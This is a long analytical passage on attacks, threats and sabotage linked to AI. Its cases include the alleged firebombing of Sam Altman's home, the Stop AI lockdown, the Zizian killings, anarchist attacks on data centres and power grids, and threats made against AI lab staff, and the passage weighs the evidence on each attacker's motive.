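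The defence also says prosecutors have overcharged him. Ward called the case "a property crime at best", because nobody was injured, and accused prosecutors of charging vandalism as attempted murder to win a billionaire's support. Another of his lawyers, Nuha Abusamra, asked whether prosecutors would have treated the case the same way if the alleged victim had been an ordinary person.

The absence of injuries is not a defence to attempted murder, since an attempt can fail completely. Jenkins said that she would treat anybody who came to the city to commit murder just as seriously. The defence has a better argument if illness affected what Moreno-Gama intended or understood. The document looks like the prosecution's best evidence of intent, but in that case it might also be evidence of how ill he was when he wrote it.

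Judge Kenneth Wine could decide on bail without choosing between these accounts. He accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but found clear and convincing evidence that he was dangerous and kept him in jail. He called it "extraordinary" to attack someone's home with a firebomb, however ineptly.

### What each account implies about motive

If the prosecutors are right, Moreno-Gama decided that the people building AI were endangering humanity, and set out to kill one of them and recruit others to kill more. His beliefs about AI would then be a large part of the explanation for the attack, but they would not explain why he turned to violence when nearly everyone else who shares them has not.

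If the defence is right about the psychosis, it might have produced a delusion about AI or Altman that only sounded like the public debate, or it might have weakened the judgement of someone whose fear of extinction was sincere and fairly ordinary. Ward has not said publicly what he believed during the alleged psychosis, and the blacked-out medical report may be the only document that describes those beliefs. The line about a divine sign might reflect a delusion, or it might be conventional religious language from a young man whose family was involved with its church.

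In the reported remarks, Ward did not explain how autism is relevant to the case. Autism is a developmental condition, not a form of psychosis, and nothing made public suggests that it caused the attack.

Both accounts could be partly true, because planning does not rule out psychosis. Someone with a delusion may still be able to rent a car, book a hotel and write a long document. Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's server about two years before the attack, well before he began to see a psychiatrist, so his interest in AI risk was probably not just a symptom of the crisis that Ward describes. But he spent most of those two years in the server without attacking anyone, and a serious illness that became apparent early in 2026 is a plausible explanation for the change.

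On that reading, Moreno-Gama's beliefs about AI would explain why he chose Altman, and illness would help to explain why he chose violence. Fleming similarly concluded that Kaczynski's ideology explains his targets better than it explains his wish to kill. Kaczynski's private journals were available to support that conclusion, but the comparable evidence about Moreno-Gama, including his medical records and most of what he wrote, is not public.

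### The search for a possible accomplice

In June, police were looking for a young woman who might have helped Moreno-Gama. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes records that the *San Francisco Chronicle* had obtained. They show that he checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April. On 8 April an unidentified woman called the hotel to request a late checkout for him. He spent that night in Redding, in the far north of California, and returned to the hotel on 9 April, the day before the attack.

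The call led police to consider whether he was coordinating with someone. It is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because a friend, a relative or someone he had just met could have made the call without knowing about his plans. The trip to Redding is harder to explain, and the authorities have not said why he went or what he did there.

Commentators have generally treated Moreno-Gama as acting alone. If a second person knew of the plan and helped with it, his mental state would be a less complete explanation of the attack. When Maxwell wrote, police had not named the woman or announced any arrest, and neither the federal complaint nor the state charges mention an accomplice.

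### The courts since May

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to all state charges on 5 May. A preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, was scheduled for 15 May. No decision was made then, and on 8 July a judge set a new date of 19 August. Moreno-Gama had asked for the extension, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

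The July hearing also dealt with mental health diversion, in which a Californian court suspends a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment and may eventually dismiss the charges. Maxwell had reported in June that the defence was seeking it. The court heard that the defendant had a qualifying diagnosis, but Ward said after the hearing that the defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being. She said that he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment.

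News organisations do not seem to have reported whether the 19 August hearing took place or what happened at it. There is no public sign that either the state or the federal case had ended in a plea, a verdict or a dismissal by early December 2026. The latest detailed reports, from the summer, describe both prosecutions as pending.

### The gunfire two days later

Early on Sunday 12 April, someone in a passing car apparently fired a gun near Altman's home. Fox News (2026), citing *The San Francisco Standard*, reported that security staff heard a shot and a camera recorded the car's number plate. Police traced the car to a 25-year-old woman, arrested her and a 23-year-old man at a house in the city, and seized three firearms.

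Some early coverage presented this as a second attack on Altman. Shapiro (2026) wrote in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* that police said shots had hit the house, but noted that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted it deliberately. But the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) described only "possible shots fired" and a car that drove past a residence, and did not mention Altman, OpenAI or a motive.

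Police booked both people on suspicion of negligent discharge, which means firing a gun recklessly. They did not announce an arrest for shooting at an inhabited house, a separate and more serious offence in California. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone had targeted his home. This denial is somewhat credible, because OpenAI had little reason to play down a real attack on its chief executive three days after a firebombing.

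Neither police nor prosecutors seem to have announced what happened to the two suspects. Nobody has produced evidence that they cared about AI or knew whose house they were passing. Unless such evidence appears, the gunfire does not belong in a count of attacks on people who build AI.

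## Two disputed cases: the Stop AI threat of 2025 and the Zizians

Two earlier episodes are possible precedents for the attack on Altman's home. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of a reported threat from an activist who feared that AI would kill everyone. The activist's fear of AI is well documented, but no attack took place. Between 2022 and January 2025, six people died in incidents involving the Zizians, a small group that grew out of a Californian community preoccupied with AI risk. There is little evidence that AI had anything to do with these deaths.

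### How Stop AI differs from PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023. According to Goldman, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, now PauseAI's largest single funder, inspired the group's name. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore leads from Berkeley, is a separate organisation.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter launched Stop AI in 2024, after both had been involved in PauseAI. They left PauseAI over tactics. They wanted to break the law, for instance by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, and PauseAI's leaders would not allow it. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Instead of a pause, Stop AI wants a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

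PauseAI US says its volunteers must sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent. Its organisers check placards before a protest and reject any that might suggest violence, such as those with pictures of blood. They also assign someone to keep the pavement clear.

Stop AI used confrontational tactics. Police arrested protesters who locked the front doors of OpenAI's office in February 2025, and Kirchner, Reichstadter and a third organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn, were later due to stand trial for blocking the company's doors. In early November 2025 a member of the group's defence team walked on stage during a public interview with Altman and served him with a subpoena. Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. He had used similar tactics before he campaigned against AI. In 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against a Supreme Court ruling on abortion, so his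 willingness to break the law did not come from the AI-risk argument.

All of this was civil disobedience, and it hurt nobody. Stop AI was the radical flank of its movement, using more extreme tactics than the mainstream, but it was still committed to nonviolence.

### The week of the lockdown

Most of what is known about the days before the lockdown comes from a public statement by Stop AI. According to the statement, Kirchner assaulted another member who had refused him access to the group's funds. Goldman identifies the member as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, and writes that during the dispute Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Kirchner's behaviour made Hall fear that he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees.

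Stop AI says it kept Kirchner away from the money, reported its concerns to the police and expelled him. Members met him later on the day of the assault, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. They were in touch with him until the evening of Thursday 20 November, and did not think he had a weapon or posed an immediate threat.

Just before four the next morning, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI, according to The Atlantic. He was supposed to speak to reporters outside the courthouse at eight, with the other defendants in the door-blocking case. Members found his home unlocked and could not find him. They then began warning security staff at the main American companies developing superintelligence, and published the statement, which named him, to reach anyone else who might be in danger.

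WIRED reconstructed the police record from a crime-tracking app and archived police radio. Shortly before 11 a.m., someone called 911 about a man who was allegedly making threats and intended to harm people near OpenAI's offices. Someone on the police radio named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons to target other OpenAI sites. Goldman reports that callers told police he had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people".

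That afternoon OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. It sent them photographs of the man and told them to take off their badges when they left and avoid clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity".

The callers described a threat to commit murder, but Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. The radio message suggested that Kirchner might have a weapon, but Stop AI did not think he did. The callers may have known something that Stop AI did not. Alternatively, people passing on Hall's fear that Kirchner might get a weapon may have turned it into a report that he might already have one. No threat in Kirchner's own words seems to be public.

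No attack followed. Hall, also known as Yakko, spent weeks searching the Bay Area for Kirchner, who had allegedly assaulted him. SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* reports that Hall feared Kirchner would hurt other people or himself. In mid-April 2026 Goldman wrote that Kirchner was still missing, and nobody seems to have announced since then that he has been found. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025.

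### Whether the threat counts as AI-risk violence

Kirchner believed that AI threatened everyone's life. In the notice for the press conference that he missed, he said that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of the people he loved and everyone else on Earth, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Someone who means this literally may come to feel that blocking a door is too weak a response. Techdirt's headline presents the episode as a warning about such rhetoric, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both campaign groups, told Goldman that the lockdown was one of the "warning signs" before the attack on Altman's home.

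However, Kirchner had been organising protests about AI since at least February 2024, apparently without hurting anyone. His belief that AI might kill everyone therefore doesn't explain what changed in November 2025. The known trigger was a quarrel about money and tactics, and the only person he allegedly hurt was a fellow activist.

The belief may still have made the quarrel worse. Someone who thinks his group is one of the few things preventing human extinction has a lot at stake in an argument over how it spends its money. Kaufmyn told The Atlantic that Kirchner "had the weight of the world on his shoulders".

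He may also have had more than one reason to oppose AI. In a press release the year before, Stop AI quoted him as saying he would find "life not worth living" if AI replaced people in scientific discovery and took over their jobs. A safe and obedient AI could do both, so he would probably have objected to some AI that posed no risk of extinction, as Kaczynski did.

The people who reported Kirchner are as relevant to the question as he is. Stop AI's members shared his aim of a permanent ban on superintelligence, and some had broken the law for it, but they kept him away from the money, went to the police and warned the companies they were campaigning against. The group's beliefs may have led one member towards violence, but others who shared those beliefs tried to prevent it.

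The tone of their statement was less impressive. They told Kirchner that as far as they knew he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from", although they had just accused him of assault, and they ended with the slogan "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on an online forum called the slogan "really inappropriate" on a day when hundreds of people had reason to be afraid of the group's co-founder.

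The episode is best counted as a reported threat rather than an attack. Fear of extinction was probably part of the motive.

### Who the Zizians are

The rationalists are a loose community, strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area, who try to reason more accurately and act on the results. Many worry about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of their best-known writers. Jack LaSota, a blogger who uses the name Ziz, moved to the area in 2016 to study the dangers that AI might pose to humanity. Courthouse News reports that she gained a following among AI theorists and technology bloggers, and that her group, the Zizians, has about ten known members. The group broke with the rationalists around 2019, according to The Independent. In August 2022 LaSota faked her death. Her sister and a friend reported that she had fallen from her boat into San Francisco Bay, and the Coast Guard searched for 30 hours.

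LaSota rejects the name "Zizian", and her lawyers say she denies that she and her friends have formed a cult. Michelle Zajko, another alleged member, complained in a letter to the media that reporters had made the group sound like the Manson family. "My friends and I aren't a murder cult and haven't murdered 6 people," she wrote, as quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

The usual count of six deaths includes two people from the group. One died during the alleged attack on a landlord in 2022 and the other in a shootout with border agents. Prosecutors accuse people associated with the group of killing the other four.

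| Date and place | Who died | Accused | Latest known state of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Vallejo, California | An alleged attacker, shot by the landlord, Curtis Lind | Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao | Stalled in January 2026 |
| 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Rita and Richard Zajko | Michelle Zajko, their daughter | Charged in June 2026; denies it |
| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder | Pleaded not guilty in March 2025 |
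| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, US Border Patrol agent | Teresa Youngblut | Pleaded not guilty; preparing for trial |
| The same shootout | Felix Bauckholt, also known as Ophelia, Youngblut's passenger | Nobody, in published reports | None reported |

#### The landlord

Leatham and Dao had been Lind's tenants. Prosecutors allege that they took part in a 2022 assault that left him badly wounded. Hopkins (2025) reports that Lind shot two of the people he said were attacking him, killing one. Since Lind survived, the murder case against Leatham and Dao presumably concerns the death of their companion.

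Lind, who was 82, was due to testify in that case. Prosecutors say that Snyder, a 22-year-old computer scientist who had studied at Oxford, lay in wait outside Lind's property and stabbed him to stop him from testifying. Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025) describes the charge. No verdict in Snyder's case seems to have been reported since his plea.

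The case against the two tenants was still stalled in late January 2026, when the Washington Examiner published *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026). A judge suspended the proceedings against Dao over doubts about Dao's fitness to stand trial, and considered trying the two defendants separately. Leatham has repeatedly disrupted hearings. At one in February 2025, she chanted that it was "a show trial to coordinate the genocide of transgender people", according to Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025).

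#### The parents

Someone shot Rita and Richard Zajko in the head at home on New Year's Eve 2022, their daughter Michelle's 30th birthday. Michelle had been estranged from them for about a year. Hours before the shooting, her mother had texted her to apologise for the rift, and Michelle had not replied. A neighbour's camera recorded a car arriving and a high voice that seemed to shout "Mom". Police later found Michelle's driving licence in the house.

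The district attorney, Tanner Rouse, charged Zajko three and a half years later. VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was no "smoking gun" and that the case rested on evidence investigators had collected over years. That evidence allegedly includes a list she drafted of mistakes made during the killings, according to Law & Crime. Rouse is certain that she was in the house and arranged the deaths, but he does not claim to know whether she fired the gun, and he thinks others were involved. He also said the motive was difficult to identify. Zajko denies any involvement and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself, the San Mateo Daily Journal reports.

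#### The border agent

In January 2025 a hotel worker in Vermont reported two guests who seemed to be wearing black tactical clothing and protective equipment. Officers watched the pair, Youngblut and Bauckholt, for several days. On 20 January Maland stopped their car, and he and Bauckholt died in the shooting that followed. Federal prosecutors have charged Youngblut with murder and intend to seek the death penalty.

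The defence disputes the official account of the stop. *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026) describes a filing in which Youngblut's lawyer, Steven Barth, says another federal agent had ordered Maland to find a pretext for stopping the car. Such an order would not by itself excuse a killing, but on either account officers started the encounter, and Maland was simply the agent who pulled the car over. No public evidence suggests that Youngblut had gone to Vermont to attack anyone.

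A hearing on 28 September 2026 was the first in the case in more than a year. Judge Christina Reiss was worried about how long prosecutors were taking to share evidence, and she scheduled another hearing for 23 November, according to Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*.

#### The links between the cases

Some evidence connects these cases. Prosecutors accuse Zajko of lying to buy firearms and of giving Youngblut a gun used in the Vermont shooting. Open Vallejo's *Suspects in killings of Vallejo witness, Vermont Border Patrol agent connected* (2025) reports, based on public records, that Snyder and Youngblut applied for a marriage licence in November 2024.

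Maryland police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank in February 2025 after a landowner complained about people parked in box trucks on his property. All three face state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. LaSota also faces a federal gun charge, on which she will represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026). Pennsylvania police charged her with obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths. None of the charges against her in these reports is for murder.

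### What the group is said to believe

Open Vallejo describes the ideology that Snyder and Youngblut appeared to follow as "vegan Sith", a label its adherents chose. The Sith are the villains of the *Star Wars* films, who draw power from anger. Other reports describe radical beliefs about animal rights, gender identity and AI. It is uncertain which members held which beliefs, because the group had so few members and so little agreed doctrine.

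The group's views on animals may have changed what it wanted from AI. Most people who worry about AI want it to stay under human control. But someone who gives animals the same moral weight as people might see a perfectly obedient AI as a disaster, because most of the humans it obeyed would eat meat. News reports do not show whether LaSota's followers reasoned this way.

LaSota also reportedly took a strong interest in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Yudkowsky and others have argued that an agent should sometimes choose as if it were setting a policy that other people can predict. Blackmail is the standard example. Suppose a blackmailer demands $10 and threatens to do damage that would cost the victim $100 and the blackmailer $5. Once he has made the threat, the victim saves $90 by paying. But if the blackmailer could foresee a refusal, he would not make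 the threat, because he would gain nothing from it and lose $5 by carrying it out. People therefore do better if they are known never to pay.

According to some accounts of her blog, LaSota concluded that one should never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences. This doesn't follow from the example, in which the blackmailer can predict the victim's policy and is deterred by it. A border agent who stops a stranger's car knows nothing about the driver's policy. If the driver resists, officers will usually respond with more force, because their job requires it and they are not calculating a profit. A policy of never backing down then leads to the fights it was supposed to prevent.

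### Whether the killings count as AI-risk violence

The best reason to count them is that the group might not have existed without the AI-risk argument. LaSota came to California because of that argument, which also gave her an audience used to following unusual arguments to drastic conclusions. If her followers accepted her version of decision theory, they may also have been more likely to escalate an ordinary conflict. VTDigger reports that the group's beliefs centre on veganism and on preventing AI from doing harm, so AI was apparently a lasting concern.

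But none of the four people whom members are accused of killing had any known role in AI research. Lind, a landlord, was allegedly murdered to silence him as a witness. The Zajkos, a couple of retirement age, died after a family rift, and Maland, a border agent, died after a traffic stop. None of these killings seems likely to have slowed the development of AI, and no reported accusation includes a claim that the killer thought it would.

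Decision theory is also separate from the AI-risk argument. People can believe that AI could cause human extinction without having any view on blackmail, or refuse every threat on principle without worrying about AI. LaSota's version of decision theory could at most help to explain why a confrontation turned violent, but not why the confrontation was with a landlord.

Concern about AI therefore seems to have helped bring the Zizians together, but some members are accused of killing people for other reasons. Counting their cases as AI-risk violence would add more deaths than all other cases combined, and would make the total a poor measure of the danger to AI researchers.

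### Isolation, quarrels and the end of the world

In both episodes, people moved into smaller and smaller groups. Kirchner went from PauseAI to Stop AI, which then expelled him. LaSota's circle broke with the rationalists, and she later let even her family think she was dead. Zajko stopped speaking to her parents. Each break cut them off from people who might have disagreed or noticed something was wrong.

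It is less clear that isolation caused any violence. Groups push some people out partly because those people are already difficult or frightening, so isolation can result from the same problems that lead to violence. Stop AI expelled Kirchner after the alleged assault, so the expulsion cannot have caused it. But losing his friends and his cause in the same week could have made him more dangerous afterwards.

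The two cases also differ in how much evidence there is of belief in an imminent end. Kirchner clearly believed in one. There is evidence that LaSota worried about AI when she arrived in 2016, but hardly any that the Zizian defendants thought the end was near when the killings took place. Leatham's outburst in court was about the persecution of transgender people, and a belief that the authorities are planning a genocide is a more direct reason to resist them than a forecast about superintelligence.

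Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Kirchner did that kind of organising for well over a year, but if Stop AI's account is accurate, it stopped being enough for him during a fight with his colleagues over money.

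## Attacks over surveillance, war, data centres and personal grievances

Kirchner and LaSota had both associated with people who feared that AI would end the world. Most of the attackers in Lubrano's survey of recent anti-technology violence have no known connection to such people. These attackers cite surveillance, war, pollution and electricity as their reasons, and some belong to movements older than the current public debate about AI.

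### European anarchists

#### The IBM laboratory and Roberto Adinolfi

In April 2010 Swiss police stopped a car near Zurich and found explosives. The three people inside had planned to attack a nanotechnology centre that IBM was building nearby. They were green anarchists who objected to nanotechnology as a new way for companies to exploit nature and control people. They were carrying letters that claimed the attack for the Earth Liberation Front, a name environmental saboteurs had used since the 1990s. A Swiss court convicted them the following year. ITS sent its first bomb a year after their arrest.

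In May 2012 two anarchists shot Adinolfi in the leg in Genoa. He ran Ansaldo Nucleare, which builds nuclear power stations and at the time belonged to Finmeccanica, an engineering group that also made weapons. Lubrano attributes the shooting to the Informal Anarchist Federation, a network whose cells act independently under a shared name. In its letter, the cell condemned both companies and warned that a disaster like Fukushima would eventually happen in Europe. Both gunmen later admitted the shooting in court.

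That warning makes the case harder to classify, because fear of a nuclear catastrophe was part of the motive. But the gunmen feared a kind of accident that had already happened, since reactors at Fukushima had melted down the year before. A failure of lawful opposition in Italy cannot explain the attack, because Italian voters had rejected new nuclear power stations in a referendum eleven months earlier.

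#### Meudon, Berlin and Pisa

AI mattered most in the fire at Meudon in November 2025. The anarchists attacked a site where Equinix, which rents out space for other companies' computers, was building an "Artificial Intelligence Campus" with the heavy power supply and cooling that AI training needs. They based their accusations about surveillance and Gaza on the claim that Equinix worked with arms companies that develop AI. Lubrano reports this claim without saying whether it is true.

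The Meudon cell worried about AI systems that obey armies and police forces, whereas people who fear extinction worry that AI systems will stop obeying their makers. Research that made AI more reliable would also make it more useful to armies and police. A company could address part of the cell's complaint by refusing military customers, but that would not satisfy an anarchist who thinks technology is turning all of society into a prison.

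The Vulkangruppe, which caused the Berlin blackout of January 2026, blamed both AI and the fossil fuel industry and said it was protecting the Earth from them. The group had been attacking railways and power lines since 2011, long before AI companies' electricity use became a public issue, and Lubrano counts at least 13 attacks. The most damaging, in 2024, stopped production at Tesla's factory outside Berlin for several days and cost the company several hundred million euros by Tesla's estimate. Given this record, the group would probably have found a reason to cut the cables even if there were no AI data centres.

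The blackout was also a poor way to stop AI, because data centres usually have backup generators. Most homes do not, so the main victims were residents who lost power in midwinter.

A specific concern with AI is harder to find in the Pisa attack. On 7 April 2026, the anarchists used incendiary devices at the site of the new technology centre of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university known for robotics. At about the same time, others attacked electrical facilities near Bourges, in central France, that supply arms factories. The cells that claimed the two attacks gave war as their reason, and Lubrano mentions no separate complaint about AI.

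#### An older pattern

Anarchists had made the same complaints in attacks on different targets. In 2022 they cut power to thousands of people around Grenoble to reach a microelectronic components company and a semiconductor company, which they accused of contributing to enslavement and policing. During the 2025 Cannes Film Festival, arsonists burned a substation and pylons, which affected about 160,000 homes. They said in a statement that they were also targeting important technology factories in the area.

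Saboteurs also disrupted the journeys of about 800,000 rail passengers at the opening of the 2024 Paris Olympics. An email sent a few days later called the Games a celebration of nationalism and a "testing ground" for mass policing. Lubrano suggests that this may refer to AI surveillance, but the senders could have objected to the policing of the Olympics without thinking about AI. Counting every attack with a possible reference to surveillance as an attack on AI would make the total much larger, but most of the increase would come from guesses about motive.

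Lubrano notes that these attacks seldom injure anyone, because most are on property and infrastructure. Luck is also part of the reason, since a person who cuts a city's electricity cannot know who depends on it for heating or medical equipment.

### Cases with several motives

On 3 April 2026, Italian police arrested a man in Rome who ran an Instagram account called Nature_Pilled. He allegedly used it to spread guides to making weapons and to encourage attacks on major institutions. According to Lubrano, he wanted to destroy modern technological society as a whole. That would include AI, but there is no public sign that AI was a special concern of his.

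The account's large following is worrying, though it is difficult to say how worrying. It meant he could reach far more people than ITS ever could with a blog, but it is weak evidence of how many agreed with him. Following an account that praises nature takes no commitment, and many followers may never have seen the violent material.

The alleged plot against UFC Freedom 250, a martial arts event at the White House in June 2026, is harder to interpret. The authorities foiled the plan, and the Department of Justice said that opposition to AI data centres was one of several motives, The National reported. That list does not show which motives mattered. One test is whether the suspects would have chosen the same target without their grievance about data centres. People angry only about data centres could have picked a data centre, a technology company or an official who had approved a building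 permit. The choice of a sports event at the president's residence suggests that politics mattered more, although a suspect might have blamed the government for the data centres too.

The people who attacked a San Diego mosque in 2026 also mentioned AI. The mosque had no part in building AI, so this cannot explain why they chose their victims. Attackers who write at length about what is wrong with the world often mention whatever is in the news, and by 2026 AI was in the news every day.

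These three cases are evidence that complaints about AI now circulate among people who were already drawn to violence for other reasons. It would be a mistake to list the cases as attacks on AI.

### Data centres and the shooting in Indianapolis

On 6 April 2026, someone fired into the Indianapolis home of councillor Ron Gibson while he and his child were inside. Nobody was hurt, but the attack came closer to killing someone than most of the European sabotage. Gibson called it a "targeted attack" and said he still supported the data centre, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026).

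Police agreed that the shooting was targeted, but had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported it, and nobody seems to have announced an arrest since. The note at the scene is therefore almost the only evidence of the motive. It is good evidence, because few people would have had another reason to leave it, but it contains only three words. The writer may have been angry about noise, electricity bills or the use of land in a residential neighbourhood, and may also have hated AI. AI played at least an indirect role in the shooting, since demand for it is a large part of why companies are building so many data centres.

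A neighbourhood group formed to fight the project immediately condemned the shooting, saying in a statement, "We will not allow violence to define this movement" (Mirror Indy, 2026). Opposition to data centres was widespread in the county, and Axios described the attack as the first time that opposition had turned violent there.

Nationally, the number of peaceful opponents is much larger. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) cites a research firm's finding that hundreds of local groups were active in 42 US states by the end of 2025. The Soufan Center also read anti-AI posts and found that the hostility stemmed from economic, environmental and quality-of-life concerns, and from anger at companies and officials who seemed not to care. A small but growing number of comments were violent, though the report gives no figures for that growth. People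 who post about AI online are also not a representative sample of people who live near data centres.

Resistance continued through the second half of 2026, mostly in forms that should not count as attacks. By early August police had arrested at least 37 people that year for protesting against data centres, according to *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (Morales, 2026). Most had acted peacefully and were arrested for breaking what the article calls "petty rules". In September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described arrests of residents at public meetings and threats against local officials. Threats against officials are evidence of a willingness to do harm, but arrests for speaking out of turn are not, even when both happen at the same meeting.

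Dutch police arrested hundreds of people after a protest at a Microsoft data centre turned violent, and seized break-in tools and items they suspected came from the construction site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. The coalition Stop Dirty Data Centers demanded a halt to the expansion of AI data centres. The tools suggest that some people had planned to trespass or do damage, but the number of arrests does not show how many protesters were violent, because police often detain whole crowds.

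No physical attack on an AI laboratory or its staff seems to have come to light between August and early December 2026. Most of the incidents that became public in those months were threats, some of them more than a year old.

### Threats against laboratory staff

San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to records seen by Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026). Their *Wall Street Journal* article, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, describes a surge of violent talk and threats in the industry, but only one serious attempt at harm, the attack on Altman's home.

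On 15 April, five days after that attack, a man entered Anthropic's lobby by following closely behind an employee who had swiped a badge. He showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest.

If the man meant what he said, he was trying to prevent a murder. He may instead have been making a disguised threat, or have been unwell and frightened by the news about Altman. Guards have to treat all of these possibilities as dangerous until they know more. Researchers studying motives should leave the incident unclassified, because nothing in the account indicates what the man thought about AI.

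The other threat that Ellis and colleagues describe from that month had a personal motive. A man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted that he would skin the children of its employees as "punishment" for something he believed had been stolen. No report has linked the threat to surveillance, war or extinction.

Two more cases began in conversations with Claude. In 2025 Anthropic reported to police that a user had told Claude he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, "in his sights". *The San Francisco Standard* uncovered the case in 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. Police did not arrest the man, and he told the *Standard* he had not been serious.

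Anthropic told police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", Common Dreams reports. But the company refused to show officers the messages, citing its policy, the journalist Daniel Boguslaw writes in *The American Prospect*. Boguslaw and Common Dreams both criticise the company for monitoring its opponents, and neither takes the threat very seriously. They may be right about this man, but without the messages, outsiders have only the company's summary and his claim that he was joking, which someone who had meant the threat would also have reason to make.

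There is more evidence that the South Korean case was harmless. On 24 November 2026 a man in his forties told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by courier. Anthropic passed the conversation and his details to the FBI. The FBI alerted the South Korean police, who traced him through his internet address. Global Times' *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), citing the South Korean newspaper *Kyunghyang Shinmun*, reports that officers arrived at his home on the morning of 2 December with a tactical unit standing by, and that he told them he had been joking.

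Police found no dangerous materials and closed the case, according to an AFP report in New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper. Officers had searched his home and assessed the danger themselves, so their conclusion does not depend only on his word. He also lived across the Pacific from the building he had threatened.

It is debatable whether either man made a threat in the ordinary sense. A threatening letter to an executive is meant to frighten the person who reads it. Someone who insults a chatbot may not expect a human to see the message, and may only be venting. But people who are planning violence sometimes tell someone first, and they may now tell a chatbot. A company that reads such a message has no reliable way to know whether the writer is planning violence or only venting.

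Cases like these also make it hard to tell whether threats are increasing. They became known only because a company noticed a conversation and reported it, so the number of known cases depends partly on how closely companies watch their users. A law professor at Santa Clara University told the *Standard* that AI companies are under growing pressure to report too much, since they could be liable if a crime followed. Police could then receive more reports every year even if users became no more dangerous.

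None of the four threats described here is reported to have mentioned human extinction. They are a small, unrepresentative sample, and the motives behind the other threats in the San Francisco records are not public.

### Comparison with the extinction-motivated cases

Only two cases seem to have been motivated mainly by fear of extinction. One is the attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters, if the charges are true. The other is a threat that Kirchner reportedly made in 2025, but no attack followed.

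| Case | Target | People known to be hurt | Who was responsible | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM centre near Zurich, 2010 | Research site | None; police stopped it | Three people, convicted | None reported |
| Roberto Adinolfi, 2012 | Executive | Adinolfi | Anarchist cell; two convicted | None |
| Meudon, 2025 | Data centre site | None | Anarchist cell, by its own claim | Large: surveillance and war |
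| Berlin, January 2026 | Power cables | None | Vulkangruppe, by its own claim | Moderate: electricity use |
| Rome, April 2026 | Major institutions | None | One suspect | None reported |
| Pisa, April 2026 | Research site | None | Anarchist cell, by its own claim | Small, if any |
| Indianapolis, April 2026 | Public official | None | Unknown | Indirect, through a data centre |
| White House event, June 2026 | Sports event | None; authorities foiled it | Alleged plotters | One of several motives |
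| Reported threat to OpenAI, 2025 | Company staff | None at OpenAI | Expelled Stop AI founder, allegedly | Central: extinction |
| Altman and OpenAI, April 2026 | Executive, offices | None | One man, charged | Central: extinction |

#### Targets

In both cases involving fears of extinction, the people in danger worked for one company, while the anarchists mostly attacked property. This may be because anarchists who object to a whole system can attack any unguarded part of it, such as a cable, whereas someone who thinks a few companies are about to build an AI that will kill everyone has particular people to blame.

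But the difference could easily be a coincidence, because one side has only two cases. Someone who wanted to slow down AI would also have an obvious reason to attack a data centre, and the anarchists who shot Adinolfi had a particular person to blame. Lubrano finds that anti-technology violence has included attacks on both individuals and infrastructure for decades, so the type of target alone isn't enough to infer a motive.

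#### Injuries

The number of people hurt does not distinguish the two groups either. The only person in the table known to have been injured was Adinolfi, whose attackers were not motivated by opposition to AI. Luck affected several of the other outcomes. Bullets entered a house where a child was sleeping, and a firebomb hit a gate instead of a bedroom.

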